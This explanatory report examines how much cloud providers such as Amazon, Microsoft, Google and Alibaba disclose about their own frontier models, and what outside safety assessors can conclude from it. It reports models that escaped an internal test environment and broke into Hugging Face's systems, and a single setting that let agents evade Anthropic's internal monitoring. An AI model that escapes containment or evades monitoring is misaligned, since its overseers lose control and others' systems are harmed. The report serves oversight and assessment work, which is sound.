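# Transparency of cloud providers' own frontier AI models and what it allows outside safety assessors to conclude

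## Which models do cloud providers build themselves, and what do they publish about them?

Cloud providers rent out computing at very large scale, so customers can use their data centres over the internet instead of buying machines. The largest are Amazon, through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft with Azure and Google with Google Cloud. Alibaba leads in China. All four also sell access to large AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). On a provider's model platform, customers pick a model from a catalogue, send it text or images and pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. These platforms are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google's Vertex AI and Alibaba's Model Studio.

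Many of the models in these catalogues come from other developers, chiefly Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT. But each of the four companies also trains its own models. Some of these are frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. A frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of what the public knows about such risks comes from documents that the model's developer chooses to publish.

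### Host, seller, investor and rival

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with cloud computing, sells its models and competes with it. labindex, a directory of AI laboratories, puts Amazon's stake at $8 billion, though that figure may be out of date. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to computing from AWS, and OpenAI $138 billion. Amazon also sells both companies' models to its own customers. It added OpenAI's first models to Bedrock in August 2025, according to Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*, and has since added newer OpenAI models and Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon competes with both companies because it trains its own models for the same business customers.

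Microsoft's case is similar. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019, sells OpenAI's models on its platform and has built much of its Copilot line of office assistants on them. It also uses technology from Anthropic in Copilot Cowork. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* warns that if an outside model controls the work inside Microsoft's software, Microsoft may lose the power to act independently on that work. Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*.

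A model's presence in a cloud provider's catalogue gives little indication of who tested it. Amazon hosts Claude, but Anthropic trained and tested it and wrote its main safety documents. For its own models, Amazon does all of this and also runs the platform. A thorough report on Claude is therefore not evidence about Amazon's models, even though customers can buy both in the same place.

### The in-house families in December 2026

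A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model responds. A developer that keeps the weights closed holds them on its own machines, and customers can only send requests. Anyone can download open weights and, with the right hardware, run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

Amazon's oldest family is Titan, closed models from 2023 that were never close to the frontier. Nova, also closed, followed in December 2024. A year later Amazon announced a second generation: Nova 2 Lite for everyday work, Nova 2 Pro for harder problems, Nova 2 Sonic for speech and Nova 2 Omni for mixed media. By Amazon's own count, Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), so it was somewhat behind the best models at the time, and rivals have improved since. Amazon is now winding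 down much of the Nova family. The Next Web lists Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas among the models Amazon still supports for existing customers but no longer develops, while Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic stay.

The company has put its effort into Ergo instead, which it released with open weights on 1 December 2026. How close Ergo comes to the frontier depends on the test. In its launch announcement, Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public software engineering benchmark, against 75.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. On the very long tasks in Amazon's in-house benchmark, however, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 72.6. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on all three parts of the in-house benchmark but on only one of the nine public benchmarks. Amazon considers the in-house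 tasks the more objective measure because it kept their data out of training, which is a fair reason, but nobody outside the company can check that it did so.

Microsoft calls its models MAI, for Microsoft AI. The first large ones appeared in August 2025, and The Decoder judged them weaker than the competition. In June 2026 Microsoft presented seven more, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). Microsoft said this model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one software engineering benchmark, as The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) placed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a much weaker open-weight Chinese model, across the published benchmarks. Microsoft released another seven models in November. Microsoft AI's *Seven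 new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that one of them, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and that MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark. Microsoft's general reasoning model therefore started well behind the frontier, though the company is close to it in some specialities by its own measurements. Microsoft sells the MAI models through Foundry and keeps the weights closed.

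Google's Gemini is the only model family here that is clearly at the frontier. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and came third among all models, according to the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It measures ability, so a high score doesn't show whether a model is safe, and is if anything a reason to want better safety evidence. Gemini's weights are closed, though Google also releases smaller open-weight models called Gemma.

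Alibaba built its reputation among developers on open weights, and its Qwen models were for years among the most widely used open-weight models. In August 2026 it released the weights of its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November with closed weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), and Alibaba promises to open only smaller models of the new generation. Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (PyTorchKR, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve.

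IBM also runs a cloud business and trains its own model family, Granite. Granite models are compact, open-weight and designed for business tasks, and IBM does not aim them at the frontier.

Some models are neither fully closed nor fully open. Amazon's Nova Forge service gives paying customers access to Nova at several stages of its training, so they can mix in their own data and run the result on Bedrock. Microsoft lets developers fine-tune MAI models, which means training them further for a particular job. In both cases the customer ends up with a model that differs from the one the provider tested. AWS warns in *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) that part of the document does not apply to customised versions.

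### From training to release

The tests and documents are easiest to understand in the order they apply to a model. Suppose a cloud provider trains a model called Heron.

Before training ends, the company should have a safety framework, which is its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if a model has them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published one. The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. For Heron, one threshold might be the ability to guide a person with an undergraduate degree in biology through making a known pathogen.

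Once Heron exists, the company's staff have to find out how close it is to that threshold. They might start with a few hundred questions on laboratory work with viruses. The score will depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Say Heron answers 40% of the questions correctly on a first attempt, and 65% once the testers let it search the scientific literature, reason for longer and try several times. The company should compare the 65% with the threshold, since a determined user would make the same effort. A low score therefore means little unless the company explains how hard its testers tried.

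An uplift study tests whether a model would help a real person do harm, which good answers to exam questions do not show. Researchers compare how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model. The company could recruit 60 volunteers who have never worked in a laboratory, give all of them an internet connection and half of them Heron as well, and ask experts to grade the volunteers' plans for growing a harmless microbe. If the two groups do equally well, Heron probably adds little for people of that skill in the time they had. The study would not show how much Heron would help a trained virologist.

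In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully. A tester might tell Heron that she is writing a thriller and needs the poisoning scene to be chemically correct. Companies often hire outsiders to do this. AWS reports that it uses red-teaming firms for general matters such as safety, privacy and fairness, and specialised firms and academics for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, but it does not show that the resulting answer was dangerous, because a model can be easy to trick and still produce nothing useful to a poisoner.

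Suppose that Heron does reach the biology threshold and the framework requires safeguards. On a model platform, these usually include runtime filters, which are separate software that blocks prompts or answers while the model is in use. According to AWS, the service that runs Nova 2 Lite first filters the customer's prompt, then may add material the customer has asked for, such as web search results. The model then writes an answer, which the service filters before returning it to the customer. Filters like these might block a request for help in growing a pathogen before it reaches Heron.

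This complicates outside testing, because a person who gets a refusal through the platform may be unable to tell whether it came from the model or a filter. If the company releases Heron's weights, people who run the model on their own machines run it without the platform's filters. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, which further training can weaken or remove.

Companies tend to release a model in stages, first in a preview for limited or early customers and then to all customers at general availability. Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 in a private preview in June 2026 and later moved it to a public preview, as Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* shows. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). These stages matter for transparency because a preview can reach many people, and if the company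 publishes its safety results only at general availability, early users will have worked with the model without them.

Three kinds of document may accompany the release. In a technical report, the developer explains to other specialists how it built the model and how the model scores on benchmarks. This report would include Heron's size, training data and results in mathematics. The system card covers the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. If the company ran the pathogen questions, the uplift study and the red-teaming, the card should include the results, the amount of elicitation behind them and the company's decision about the threshold. A reader can also compare the card with the safety framework to check whether the company followed its own rules.

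The third kind of document, which Amazon calls a service card, is for customers. AWS uses it to describe a service's purpose, how it works and its limits. For example, AWS states that Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages but that its guardrails are meant for only 15 of them. Indonesian is not among the 15, which a firm planning a customer service line in that language needs to know. A service card is not the place to look for a full account of whether the model could help with a biological attack.

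Companies often use the labels less consistently than in Heron's case. They also call a system card a model card, and some split it over several reports. Readers can infer little about a document's content from its name. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* opens with the commercial advantages of buying models directly from Azure, such as unified billing. Some releases come without any of these documents. When TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) went online, Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card for its new flagship.

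### Who the outside assessors are

An outside assessor is any person or organisation that judges a developer's models or practices without being on its staff. Some are invited by the developer. Nonprofit evaluators such as California-based METR test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with access that the public does not have. Paid contractors red-team models, and the public normally sees their findings only if the developer includes them in its own documents. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the companies and can draw on knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that private testers may lack.

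AWS engages some academics as red-teamers. Others buy access to a model, or download it if the weights are open, and publish what they find. Rating projects usually run no tests of their own. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, for instance, scores companies on how much they disclose, so its scores don't measure how dangerous a model is.

Customers are by far the most numerous assessors, and AWS recommends that they test every AI service on their own material. Such tests can readily show that a model makes mistakes in their invoices, but customers are badly placed to judge whether it could help someone make a weapon. Even in ordinary auditing, they can't always see the model's reasoning. When a customer turns on extended reasoning in Nova 2 Lite, AWS charges for the reasoning text but shows only the word "redacted" in its place.

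## Why does an outside assessor depend on what the provider discloses?

A company that calls its model safe may be making any of three claims. It may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, for example that Heron could not guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen. It may mean that Heron could do this but its safeguards stop people from misusing it. Or it may mean that the company followed its own safety framework.

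Each claim can be true while the others are false, so an assessor needs separate evidence for each, and the company holds most of that evidence. A company can follow every rule in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, or break a strict framework by releasing a model that turns out to be harmless. A less capable model may be safe without filters, but a more capable one may be safe only while its filters work.

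### What an assessor needs to know

To show that a model lacks an ability, a company has to show that skilled testers tried hard to bring the ability out and failed. Suppose Heron's system card reports that the model solved none of 20 hacking tasks. The model may lack the skill, but the testers may also not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

The testers may have used an early version of Heron, which the company then trained for two more months. Customisation can also make the deployed model differ from the one tested. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) say their results are also indicative of the custom version of the model behind Nova Act, Amazon's service for agents that operate a web browser. They may be right, but an assessor would have to know what the customisation changed to check this.

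The filters may also have been on, and may have blocked answers that Heron could have given. Or the testers may have made little effort to draw out everything the model could do. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, distinguishes tests that represent a typical user from tests that represent an expert or a malicious one. Krishna and colleagues report the best result among Nova's three reasoning settings, which is the right choice for measuring the most a model can do.

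A report that Heron failed a task every time is weak evidence unless the card also states how many times the testers tried. If Heron solves a task once in 20 attempts on average, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs will produce no successes (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), but an attacker who can try 100 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one. At the usual 95% confidence, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate p as high as about 26%, found by solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05.

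The assessor needs the raw transcripts to tell why Heron scored zero on a task. It may not have known what to do, one of its tools may have crashed, or it may have refused, which isn't evidence that it couldn't do the task.

To test the claim that safeguards stop misuse, an assessor needs the filters on, with the same settings that customers get, and needs to know what the attackers could try, for how long and what got through. Settings also change after a test, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A company might relax a filter's threshold, give the model a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model, and any of these changes could make an accurate test result misleading within days.

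Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite shows why an assessor has to know whether filters were on during a test. An uplift study with nearly 800 participants put the model below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues take this as confirmation that the existing safety systems work. But if the participants used Nova without its filters, the result is evidence that the model's ability is limited and can't show that the filters work. If the filters were on, the result is evidence about the service as a whole, and an assessor still wouldn't know what the model could do without them.

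To check a claim that a company followed its framework, the assessor needs to know which version was in force, when the tests were run, when staff first used the model, whether there were any exceptions and who approved the release. Suppose Heron's card states that the company finished all its tests before release. If 500 engineers had already been using Heron as an agent for three months, the tests came too late to help prevent any harm it could do inside the company during that time. Internal use can also cause harm outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing internally in July 2026 escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Who approved the release matters because a sales executive with a launch date to meet may read a borderline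 result differently from a safety committee.

### What each level of access can establish

An assessor who can test the model directly relies less on what the provider discloses. In early 2024, most outside testers of leading models could only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough, and much of the later work on AI auditing builds on that argument.

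An assessor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and see its outputs. One successful attack is enough to prove that a failure exists, but the assessor can't prove that there are no failures, since nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. The assessor also can't study the provider's filters separately from the model. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

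With grey-box access, the assessor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose Heron refuses a request, but had a 55% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 44% chance of beginning with "Certainly". A grey-box tester can infer from these probabilities that a slightly different prompt may succeed, but a black-box tester sees only the refusal.

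White-box access lets the assessor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, and train it further. The assessor can search for attacks systematically by calculating how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer. Further training can also reveal abilities that the developer taught the model to hide but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. White-box access can also provide some evidence that a model does not have a particular flaw. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no program can predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting to that difference, though they concede that such methods are imperfect.

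None of this would reveal who approved a release. For that, the assessor needs access to documents, code, training data and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Open weights do not provide it either. Anyone with the hardware can examine the internals of Amazon's Ergo and test its abilities thoroughly, but still has to rely on Amazon for information about Bedrock's filters and the decision to release the model.

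*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the necessary minimum and points out that it works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice. Google went further in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it claimed without evidence that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Black-box testing is essential for assessing safeguards, because attackers face the finished service, but it's a poor way to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

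### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Developers have mostly treated outside assessment as optional. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025), from the industry safety body the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's claims and add independence and expertise, but recommends such assessments only "where appropriate". Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) uses the same words about using independent experts. This wording lets the company decide when outsiders assess its models and what they examine.

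In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed something closer to financial auditing. An auditor would state how much assurance an audit provides, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main forms of access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
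| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections as well | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks |

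Under the AAL scheme, AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier developers, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so even a paid audit with special access depends heavily on disclosure. The scheme is designed for closed models, and only part of it applies to open-weight models.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 for individual assessments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as saying that evaluators need at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing and time, and control over the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by asking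 for a version as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without filters or safety training. Testing both addresses the problem in Amazon's uplift study, because the first shows whether the safeguards work and the second shows what the model can do if they fail. SecureBio also reports which versions it received and whether its access was sufficient.

Neither version can show what a company does internally. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to its own safety staff's. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone who didn't know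 Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to spot this flaw, and Anthropic could have described its monitoring in good faith without mentioning the flaw.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded assessors to have the access of senior staff, control over their own reports and protection from retaliation. Companies could remove sensitive details before publication, but only for a limited time and on narrow grounds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. The developer must therefore make claims precise enough to be falsified, and "our model is safe" is too vague.

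Cloud providers' support for outside assessment is uneven. Charnock and colleagues say Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has signalled general support for embedded assessments. In September 2026, Google signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on its safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA as the signatories, but not Amazon or Microsoft.

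Even a strict standard leaves assessors with a reason to be gentle. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 can't address the hope of future access, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. He also says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These are reasons to publish the terms of each assessment along with its findings, so that readers can discount the result according to who paid, what the assessor could see and who could delete passages.

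### Do cloud providers owe more disclosure than other developers?

Everything so far applies to any frontier model developer, so the case for asking more of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba depends on what else they do.

A cloud provider can build its own model into products that people already use, so a flaw may affect an office worker who never chose the model and doesn't know its name. Amazon reports that it builds and uses AI in many of its businesses, and Google has put Gemini into its search engine and office software. In-house models often trail the strongest ones, which is a fair reason to worry less about what they can do. If Claude or GPT cannot help someone make a weapon, a weaker model from Amazon or Microsoft probably can't either. But this reasoning does not apply to Gemini, and a model that is behind overall can still be strong in a speciality such as cybersecurity. Brundage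 and colleagues also note that less capable models may later pose the risks that the strongest ones pose now. An assessor also can't tell from a model's rank whether its filters work or its developer keeps its promises.

Cloud providers also sell rivals' models beside their own. A bank that finds Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude in the same Bedrock catalogue may assume that both have passed similar tests, and Amazon profits whichever one the bank buys. If one developer publishes thorough results and another publishes a few reassuring paragraphs, the bank can't compare them, and the less careful developer saves money. Providers can answer that large business customers obtain audits and further documents under contract. Such contracts may serve the bank well, but the bank will mainly ask about its own data and its own use of the model, and the people whom a biological attack would harm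 are not parties to the contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers tend to grant access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The results therefore don't usually help anyone else, and each customer has to repeat the work or trust the seller.

In its 2025 transparency report, Amazon writes that "the model" filters prompts and answers, so the term here means the whole hosted service. Elsewhere it means only the trained network, and a sentence such as "the model refused" could refer to either. Other developers also put filters around their models, so this ambiguity isn't unique to cloud providers. But a cloud provider may offer the same network in its own products, on its platform and in versions that customers have trained further, and test results for one may not hold for the others.

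Providers reasonably object that full disclosure would help attackers get past the filters and help competitors copy their methods. Brundage and colleagues agree that some details should stay confidential, such as the particular routes to a biological or chemical weapon that a company worries about. A list of blocked phrases would also help attackers, but they would gain almost nothing from learning which version the testers used, whether its filters were on and how many times the testers ran each task. A provider can publish those facts and show the sensitive material only to assessors bound by confidentiality. SecureBio's practice suggests how to handle dangerous details, which it withholds while stating whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

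A cloud provider may also supply the assessor's computing. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator as in control of its infrastructure only if the supplier can't withdraw it at will, so free credits from a provider count as partial control. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, researchers who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because they count secure access to infrastructure as part of independence. They also cite earlier research on how dependence on industry can discourage unwelcome findings even without censorship.

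An assessor can rent machines from another company, and testing a closed model through the provider's platform requires little computing of the assessor's own. Losing access to the model would usually hinder an assessor more than losing computing, and any developer can threaten to withdraw access. Computing matters most when an assessor wants to run a large open model such as Ergo, or thousands of long agent tasks. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions state that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Under a strict reading, this could exclude an evaluator that runs its experiments on Azure from assessing Microsoft. Under a milder one, the evaluator could rent servers at the ordinary price but could not accept large discounts or credits that Microsoft could cancel after a bad report. Either way, readers would need to know who supplied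 the computing and on what terms.

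## What do system cards usually disclose, and what do they leave out?

System cards tend to give the most detail where it helps sell the model. For Nova 2, Amazon split most of what a system card would contain between its service cards and a technical report, which it also calls a model card.

### The model and how Amazon built it

A card usually opens with what the model accepts and produces, which Amazon covers thoroughly in the technical report. Nova 2 Lite takes text, images and video and answers in text, Nova 2 Pro also takes audio, and both can read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one request. Amazon leaves out the number of parameters and the architecture (how the network's parts fit together). AWS adds in the service card that Lite is a transformer, but so are nearly all large language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,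 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that only five described their model's architecture in detail.

Training data matters for safety because a model trained on thousands of virology papers may be able to answer questions that other models can't. Amazon's technical report has no section on training data. In the service card, AWS lists licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets and publicly available data, a description that would apply to almost any large model.

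AWS also links to a longer summary of the training data, which EU law requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives this summary 72% for transparency and 62% for usefulness, a C+ on both. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, bases the first mark on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the second on how easily readers can access and understand the information. Amazon got full marks for consistency but 60% for completeness, and it gave no explicit list of the large public datasets it used. The part on data processing, where an assessor would hope to learn whether Amazon removed dangerous material before training, scored 17% for completeness. The part on user data scored zero for both clarity and comprehension, although AWS states in the service card that it doesn't train its models on what customers send through Bedrock. These grades rate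 the summary as a document, so a clear description of a dangerous dataset could still earn an A.

The amount of computing used in training gives a rough idea of how capable a model might be before anyone tests it. Amazon publishes no figure for Nova 2. Of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, disclosed the computing used for their final training run. Google argued that such numbers, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. The commercial concern is convincing for a company at the frontier. IBM had less to lose, since it put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. The security concern is weaker, because an attacker can't learn how to get past a filter from the amount of computing used.

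### Test results

Developers disclose far more about ability, and 12 of the 13 published benchmark results. Amazon devotes most of its technical report to them, compares Nova 2 with Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and prints many of its prompts so that others can repeat the tests. The scores also depend heavily on elicitation. Nova 2 Pro solved 61.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and 70.0% when given more computing for each answer and run with Amazon's own agent software. Amazon quotes the higher figure in the introduction, which is a fair way to show what a model can do, but the report has no such pair of figures for the severe-risk tests, where the higher one matters more.

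None of the 13 developers disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the benchmark questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or reproduced them from its training data.

Safety takes up less than three of the fourteen main pages in Amazon's Nova 2 report. Amazon writes that Nova 2 consistently rejected unsafe prompts and performed strongly, but gives no scores. The only table in this part shows how well Nova 2 recognises harmful text, for customers who want to use it as a content moderator. Amazon notes that this ability is not directly related to the model's safety.

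In its service card, AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts and 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that invited biased answers. These rates are consistent with more than 100 unsafe answers in the first set and more than 400 in the second. The prompts are private, so nobody outside the company can tell how hard they were. AWS gives "tell me how to make a bomb" as an example of a prompt that Lite won't answer, but a model that refuses this might still answer the same question hidden in a long coding task.

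AWS makes clear that the result for toxic prompts includes the service's guardrails, but leaves unclear whether the 98% result does too. It also tested Lite on harmless prompts but didn't report how often the model refused them. That rate matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on all three safety tests.

The figures don't allow a comparison over time either. The *Amazon Transparency Report* contains Amazon's answers about an older model, Nova Premier, to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the transparency index. Amazon reports safe responses to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts. The rise from over 90% to 98% could mean that Amazon's models became safer or that the second set of prompts was easier.

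Amazon's technical report lists its tests for severe risks and some of the outside firms that took part. Amazon concludes that Nova 2 is below its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but gives no scores. It reached the weapons conclusion while its assessments were still under way. Krishna and colleagues later published figures for Nova 2 Lite.

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for this part of a system card, starting with chemical and biological tests. They wanted outsiders to be able to tell whether a developer has disclosed enough to let them judge how rigorous its tests were. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers. Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test represents, how it built and graded the test, and how hard it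 tried to elicit the model's best performance. It then reports the model's score and a baseline, such as the score of human experts, and explains how it drew its conclusion from these results.

Amazon's technical report covers the beginning and end of this list but little in between. The baseline is especially important. A score of 60% for Heron on a set of questions about laboratory work is fairly reassuring if experts score 90%, and worrying if they score 40%. Wan and colleagues drew on STREAM for their questions about testing, but they ask only a few broad questions about all risks, while STREAM covers a single test in detail. A report could fully comply with STREAM and still describe a bad test, though a reader would be able to see that the test was bad.

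### Safeguards, outside testers and known limits

AWS describes Nova 2 Lite's safeguards in some detail. Amazon trained the model to follow its design policies, runs the filters, and checks for abuse on Bedrock automatically, without human review of what customers write. But AWS doesn't report how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose Heron gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 test prompts before safety training, 10 afterwards and 2 once the filters are on. A card with only the final figure would make Heron look safe, but if the company released the weights, users could run the model without the filters and get 10 harmful answers, or retrain it and get closer to 60. Wan and colleagues found that only three of 13 developers, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, had published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and that none had published enough for outsiders to repeat such tests.

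For Nova 2, Amazon names ActiveFence and Innodata as red-teamers, five more firms as guardrail testers, and Nemesys Insights and METR as assessors of severe risks. Google and Alibaba did not disclose which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, according to Wan and colleagues. But Amazon gives no separate findings from the five guardrail testers, and it summarises the conclusions of Nemesys and METR in its own words. It also leaves out how long the testers had, what access they got and whether they were free to publish, so readers can't distinguish a firm that spent two days sending prompts from one that spent two months testing with the filters off.

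The section on known limits is often the most candid part of a card. AWS warns that Lite can sound more confident than it should, that small changes in wording can change its answers, and that customers shouldn't rely on it for professional advice in medicine, law or finance. These warnings are useful to a company building a chatbot, but they don't cover the attacks that still work against the model. A developer could report how many attacks its testers found, and how many still worked at release, without publishing them.

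### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the index in 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models that can serve as the basis for many products. The team drew its 100 yes-or-no indicators from AI research and changes in the industry, and outside researchers and an advisory board reviewed them for the 2025 edition. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern its use after release. Each is worth one point, so disclosing how much water the training used counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests.

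Two team members score each company separately and then discuss their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Companies can then respond and disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average that year.

The method has changed with each edition. In 2023 the team collected public information itself, and the average score was 37. In 2024 it asked companies to submit their own reports, and the average rose to 58, largely because companies used these reports to publish new information. In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and added 55. Only seven companies submitted reports, so the team compiled six more with the help of an AI agent and checked its findings. The average fell to 40.69, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 in their summary.

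Companies' behaviour changed less than this fall suggests. Many of the questions were harder, and the four companies scored for the first time averaged 21.5, compared with about 49 for the nine from the previous edition. Still, seven of those nine scored lower than before, and some withheld information they had once given. In 2024, for example, Amazon explained how it labelled new versions of its Titan models. A year later it said it doesn't publicly disclose its versioning protocol for Nova, which makes it harder for an assessor to know whether a test result applies to the version on sale.

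The table's last column covers the ten indicators on risks and the safeguards built into the model, the part of the index closest to safety testing.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risk and safeguard points in 2025 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | not scored | not scored | 26 | 0 |
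| IBM | Granite 3.3 | not scored | 64 | 95 | 9 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. It received every point for data, computing and other resources, and was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers with business customers have more reason to be open, because those customers take on some of the model's risks. Consistent with this, IBM advertises Granite as trustworthy. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, but the team says these did not affect the scores.

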